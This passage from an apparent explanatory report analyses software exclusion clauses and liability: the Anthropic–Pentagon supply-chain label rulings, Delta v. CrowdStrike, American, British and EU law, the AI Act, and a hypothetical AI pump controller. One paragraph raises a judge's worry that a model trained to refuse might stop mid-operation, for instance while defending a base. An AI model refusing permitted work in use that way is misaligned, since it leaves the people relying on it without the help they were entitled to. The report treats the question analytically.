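| Notice to Anthropic | None before the penalty | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
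| Label | Struck down | Upheld |

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws, because "any person" is broader than "an adversary". Both can also be in effect at once, so the military and its contractors may not use Claude in the department's systems, but other agencies may, and contractors may still deal with Anthropic in their other work. However, the courts reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's motives and the fairness of its procedure, though they considered largely the same events, and neither court has to follow the other.

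The label in Lin's case was also narrower than it sounded. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, from the law firm Wiley, reports that government lawyers accepted that the label would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write software for a military system. It would have kept the model itself out of the system.

Katsas's concern about a model that stops is reasonable, because a refusal is safe if the model was about to attack the wrong target, but not if it was helping to defend a base. Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot switch Claude off remotely doesn't fully resolve this concern, because training can make a model refuse without anyone switching it off. The military and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before use, and they could check for such refusals then.

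Claude's unreliability supported arguments on both sides. Anthropic thought Claude too unreliable to choose targets. At a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". But other companies' language models are unpredictable too, so unpredictability can't explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed a contract with OpenAI. The Pentagon treated the two companies differently because of the terms each would accept and how far it trusted each one.

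On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Vincent (2026) reported in DefenseScoop that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in November that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing that month.

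### Who should decide what a model is fit for

A model's maker is well placed to judge it, because it knows what it trained the model to do and has seen it fail in many more situations than one customer is likely to test. To have 99% confidence that a model would attack the wrong target no more than once in 10,000 engagements, the military would need about 46,000 realistic engagements without a mistake, by the formula used for other software. The enemies in those engagements would have to be trying to deceive the model. A maker that doubts anyone has such evidence has good reason not to sell the model for this use, especially since civilians would suffer much of the harm from a mistake.

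The Pentagon's best argument is that safety depends on the whole system, most of which Anthropic can't see. The company doesn't know which sensors feed the model, what other barriers a weapon has, or whether the alternative would kill more people. IEC 61508 likewise leaves the hazard analysis to whoever is responsible for the equipment. Unlike a company, which answers mainly to its owners, the military also answers to the law, Congress and an elected president. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception. An officer facing incoming missiles could not do that. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage restrictions.

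NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes. The immediate disagreement was therefore about who would decide how Claude could be used.

Both arguments can be right. Anthropic's knowledge of Claude is a good reason to refuse to supply it for a particular use, and the Pentagon's responsibility for its weapons is a good reason to choose another supplier. Lin noted that the Pentagon was free to do so, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. It is harder to explain why the Pentagon also needed the label. Its lawyers said that ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk from Anthropic as a subcontractor. Lin replied that the original justification had not mentioned this risk and that other rules already seemed to cover it.

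Anthropic's refusal is better evidence about reliability than a standard exclusion clause, which costs a vendor almost nothing. Anthropic risked an agreement worth up to $200 million, and later estimated that the government's measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions. If its leaders had privately thought Claude was ready to choose targets, they would have had a strong reason to agree. But the company offered a judgment about Claude without a measured failure rate, and it may have had reasons to refuse besides reliability, since it also described its limits as essential to its founding purpose.

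### Fail-safe reviews for nuclear weapons

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit organisation in Washington, has called on every nuclear-armed state to carry out a "fail-safe review" of its weapons, warning systems and command networks. Reviewers would look for ways an accident, a false warning, an unauthorised act or a cyberattack could lead to a launch. The United States carried out such a review in the early 1990s under the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress later ordered another.

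Such a review can find dangers that a ban on autonomous weapons would miss. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement would still allow a language model to summarise radar warnings for an officer who has a few minutes to advise the president. The officer might see only what the model had selected, and would have little time to catch a mistake. A review could test the arrangement by planting false warnings in exercises and counting how many the officers recognise. The government would almost certainly keep the results secret, so outsiders could not check whether anyone had fixed the weaknesses.

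## What an exclusion clause does in law

An exclusion clause is part of a contract, so it binds the customer who accepted it. An airline passenger or a neighbour of a chemical plant has not accepted it, and can usually sue the vendor as though the clause did not exist. Sun tried to make its Java clause reach more people by requiring users to pass the notice on, but the notice still went only to people who handled the software, not to those near a machine it controlled.

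### Warranties and injuries in American law

In the United States, sales of goods come under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that nearly every state has adopted. Courts often apply Article 2 to software that a customer installs, and less consistently to cloud services. Under the code, a typical sale includes an implied warranty of merchantability, which is an unwritten promise that the goods are fit for their ordinary purposes. A second implied warranty, that the goods are fit for the buyer's particular purpose, arises only if the seller has reason to know of that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment.

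Section 2-316 lets the seller disclaim both warranties. A written disclaimer has to be conspicuous, so licences often print it in capitals. A disclaimer of merchantability also has to mention that word or use a phrase such as "as is". A statement that software is not intended for reactors also helps the vendor, because a customer who has read it can hardly claim to have relied on the vendor's judgment that the software would suit a reactor.

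A disclaimer is much weaker against a specific promise. If a vendor states in a data sheet that a program can safely control a pump, a general disclaimer cannot cancel that statement where the two conflict. The vendor may still keep the data sheet out of the case if the contract states that it is the entire agreement, as CrowdStrike's standard terms do.

Under section 2-719, the parties can agree that the buyer will get only a repair or a refund. They can also exclude consequential losses, such as lost production, unless the exclusion is unconscionable (grossly unfair). Under the code, courts presume that excluding damages for personal injury from consumer goods is unconscionable, but they make no such presumption about commercial losses. A company that sells heating controllers to households therefore can't normally exclude damages for burns, but courts will usually hold a factory to a clause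 that excludes damages for a lost day's production.

Injured people often sue in tort, the part of the law that covers wrongs outside contracts. Section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, an influential 1998 summary of American law, gives the usual rule that disclaimers and limits in a contract do not bar a product liability claim for injury caused by a new product. The rule protects even a buyer who agreed to the clause.

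The claimant may have more trouble showing that software on its own is a "product", because American courts haven't settled the question. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI, but other courts have treated software as a service or as information. Someone who can't bring a product liability claim can still sue for negligence, but must show that the vendor failed to take reasonable care.

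### The British ban

Under section 2 of Britain's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude or limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence, even against another business. It can exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 has a similar ban for consumer contracts. The 1977 Act exempts some international contracts, which matters for software sold across borders.

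An exclusion clause can still be evidence that a British vendor wasn't negligent, although it can't excuse negligence if there was some. A vendor that told customers not to use its software in reactors, and didn't know that one of them had, has a fair argument that it took reasonable care.

CrowdStrike's terms make some allowance for foreign laws of this kind. For Australian consumers, they state that the company does not seek to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. The drafting is careless here too, because the Australian text replaces "Section 12", which concerns US government customers, but the limit on liability is in section 10.

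### Delta against CrowdStrike

The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024 led to a prominent test of such terms, though over financial losses rather than injuries. Delta Air Lines sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. According to ASIS International, Delta claimed more than $500 million in out-of-pocket losses and estimated that it cancelled 7,000 flights, affecting about 1.3 million people.

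In the reported arguments, CrowdStrike relies on its cap on damages, not on its list of dangerous uses. Its standard terms exclude lost profits and consequential losses, and limit any other liability to the fees for the product concerned. Delta's contract, from June 2022, may differ in detail but also limits liability. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike says any damages would be in the single-digit millions. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of what Delta says it lost.

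CrowdStrike also invoked Georgia's economic loss rule, as NBC Philadelphia reported. The rule generally stops a company that has lost only money under a contract from suing in tort, where it might avoid the contract's limits.

On 16 May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. By the account in KSL's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, Delta can pursue these claims:

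- gross negligence, meaning carelessness much worse than an ordinary mistake
- computer trespass, which concerns changes to Delta's computers without its permission
- a narrowed claim of fraud

Ellerbe noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on one computer, but she did not find that CrowdStrike was grossly negligent. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* explains that a Georgia court cannot dismiss a claim at this stage unless it is certain that the claim could not succeed. Its account is more favourable to CrowdStrike and lists fraud among the claims that Ellerbe threw out, along with product liability and deceptive business practices.

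Courts in Georgia, as in many other states, generally refuse to let a contract excuse gross negligence, so if Delta proves it, Delta can argue that the cap does not apply. Transportation Today reads the ruling as a sign that the cap will limit the damages anyway. The difference could be hundreds of millions of dollars, so the wording of the cap and the quality of CrowdStrike's testing matter far more in this case than whether Falcon was "fault-tolerant".

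CrowdStrike stated in the *Commitments and Contingencies* note of the annual report it filed in March 2026 that the two sides in the case were still gathering evidence. There appears to have been no judgment or announced settlement since.

Passengers of Delta and other airlines had accepted no terms from CrowdStrike, so the cap could not bind them. Some sued for negligence and public nuisance. They sought compensation for losses including new flights, hotel rooms and missed work, according to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025). A federal court in Texas dismissed their case in June 2025 for a reason unrelated to the contract. According to CrowdStrike's announcement (2025), the court held that the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims related to airline services. The passengers' appeal was pending in March 2026.

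A cap also doesn't limit the vendor's other costs from an accident. By the end of January 2026, CrowdStrike had recorded about $178 million in expenses from the outage and related matters, after allowing for insurance. Customers' insurers are also disputing what they owe. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports an insurer's argument that it owes United Airlines nothing because third parties have already fully compensated the airline.

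### Software as a product in the European Union

American courts have left open whether software is a product. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), software is a product whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. If a defect injures someone, the manufacturer is liable even if it was not negligent. Under Article 15, no contract can limit or exclude this liability towards the injured person.

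The new rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and a 1985 directive still covers older ones. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to change their laws. As of early December 2026, courts have therefore not yet interpreted the new rules.

Only individuals, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and the loss of private data. Delta therefore could not have used the directive to recover lost revenue.

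A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts have to consider its "reasonably foreseeable use", which includes some misuse. They also consider labels and instructions, so an exclusion clause is relevant, but a warning cannot by itself make a defective product safe. If a vendor's licence forbids use in pumps but its support staff have spent a year answering questions from pump makers, the vendor could hardly argue that this use was unforeseeable.

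The directive's preamble describes foreseeable use as including use that results from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A vendor might use this wording to argue that a customer who breaks a licence is not acting lawfully. The injured person could reply that this would let a contract defeat the claim indirectly, when Article 15 prevents it from doing so directly. The reply seems stronger, but a court will have to decide.

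The preamble also comes close to requiring fail-safe design. A product that relies on an internet connection could be defective if it does not stay safe when the connection fails.

A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, but may not know how the software works. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it should have disclosed. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect was likely, and the company can then try to disprove it. The preamble gives the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such complexity. A neural network that nobody can trace from requirement to code is therefore a problem for its manufacturer in court as well as during certification.

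The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, and the injured person can collect the full amount from either. The component maker is not liable if it proves that the defect came from the product's design or from the product maker's instructions. The product maker can also agree not to seek reimbursement from a small software supplier. Neither the defence nor such an agreement reduces what the injured person can claim.

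The directive leaves out free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. If a pump maker builds such software into its product, the pump maker is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. The volunteers therefore don't need an exclusion clause to avoid liability under the directive. The directive applies to a company that charges for open-source software as it does to any other manufacturer.

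### Why nuclear suppliers rarely pay

The directive also leaves out nuclear accidents to the extent that an international convention ratified by member states covers them. The main ones are the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963. Under both, the plant's operator alone is liable to the public for nuclear damage, whoever caused the accident, and must carry insurance or other financial cover.

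Under this arrangement, the people living nearby do not have to work out which of several hundred suppliers made the faulty part. It also makes suppliers willing to sell, since a company that earns a few thousand dollars from a valve would not accept the risk of paying for an evacuated city. Insurers prefer it too, because they can put all the cover they are willing to offer into one policy instead of dividing it among suppliers who might have to pay for the same accident.

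The United States gets a similar result in a different way. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, a supplier can be liable, but insurance and a fund that reactor operators pay into cover whoever is liable, up to about $16 billion.

A supplier in these countries therefore has the least need of an exclusion clause for the disaster that the clause usually names. Under the conventions, the operator can recover its payments from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. The operator can also recover them from an individual who caused the damage deliberately. The clause is more useful for losses that the conventions don't cover, such as damage to the plant itself and lost electricity sales. It may also matter after an ordinary accident, such as a valve moving unexpectedly and crushing a worker's hand, though the limits on excluding liability for injury then apply. Some countries, including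 Austria, have not ratified any of the conventions.

### Intended purpose under the AI Act

A vendor's statement about intended use can carry more weight with European regulators than it does in court. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" AI systems, a category unrelated to Sun's "High Risk Activities". The category includes safety components used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A system's classification depends largely on its "intended purpose", which the Act defines by the provider's instructions, technical documentation and sales material. A vendor that advertises its system to waterworks therefore can't keep it out of the category by excluding them in the licence.

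Under Article 25, a customer who turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose becomes its provider in law and takes on the duties of risk management, testing and record-keeping. The original provider must then cooperate and supply the information and technical access that the customer needs, unless it has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one (Article 25(2)).

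One sentence in a licence can thus spare a vendor substantial work. Its wording matters, as it did when volunteers argued about "licensed" in Sun's open-source terms. A ban on high-risk uses fits the exemption in Article 25(2) well. The phrase "not designed or intended for" is less certain to qualify, because it doesn't forbid changing the system into a high-risk one. A vendor that permits dangerous uses with human review would struggle to claim the exemption for those uses. Article 25(2) also does not remove the separate duty under Article 53 for makers of general-purpose models to give basic documentation to companies that build on their models.

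The exemption is odd from a safety engineer's point of view, because a customer who ignores the exclusion gets less information about the model than one whose vendor excluded nothing. Under the Act, a customer who ignores the exclusion cannot show that the system complies, and so should presumably choose a different component.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied the high-risk duties from 2 August 2026 to uses such as water supply, and from 2 August 2027 to safety components in products such as lifts. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Companies should therefore check the current text of the Act for the dates that apply.

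The EU AI Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a licence term that bans weapons use has no effect under the Act for a purely military system. In the United States, such a term might help a supplier defend against a design-defect claim. Under the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. A clause saying that a model is unfit for weapons might count towards that warning, though a list of the model's known failures would be better evidence.

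### An excluded model in a pump controller

Suppose an AI company's licence forbids any use of its model in which a failure could injure someone. A pump maker builds the model into a controller anyway, to monitor the water pressure and stop the pump if the pressure gets too high. A waterworks installs the controller, the model misjudges a reading, and a water main bursts and injures a pedestrian.

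| Possible defendant | United States | European Union, if the controller was sold after 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker | Liable if the controller was defective or the pump maker was negligent | Liable if the controller was defective, even without negligence |
| AI company | Liable if the model itself was defective, if the company had a substantial part in building it into a defective controller, or if it was negligent | Liable if a defect in the model made the controller defective, unless the company proves that the controller's design was to blame |
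| Waterworks | Liable if negligent, unless it has immunity as a public body | Depends on national law, usually on negligence |

The pump maker is in the worst legal position. A pressure switch that cut the power independently of the model would probably have prevented the accident. The exclusion clause was written to protect the AI company, but it also helps the pedestrian's case against the pump maker because it is evidence that the AI company had warned against this use.

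The AI company's liability depends largely on what it knew about the intended use. If the pump maker signed up online and never mentioned pumps, the company can argue that a model suitable for drafting letters is not defective merely because it misread a pressure, and that the defect was the controller's lack of an independent cut-off. This argument is much weaker if the company's engineers spent a month adapting the model to the pump. An American court could then treat the company as a participant in the controller's design, and a European court would have little doubt that the use was foreseeable.

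Under the AI Act, the pump maker became the provider of a high-risk system when it gave the model a high-risk purpose, but the AI company did not have to help it comply. If the high-risk duties applied when the pump maker sold the controller, and the pump maker failed to meet them, the pedestrian could ask a court to presume that the controller was defective.

The contract matters again when the two companies divide the damages. Suppose the damages are $2 million, and the pump maker paid $30,000 for the model under an American contract that caps liability at the fees paid. The pump maker could recover at most $30,000 from the AI company, and perhaps nothing, because it broke the licence.

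In the EU, if both companies are liable, the pedestrian can collect the whole sum from either. If the AI company pays, it can try to recover the money from the pump maker, whose breach of the licence should strengthen the claim. But if the pump maker has gone bankrupt, the AI company may have to bear the full cost of a use it had forbidden.
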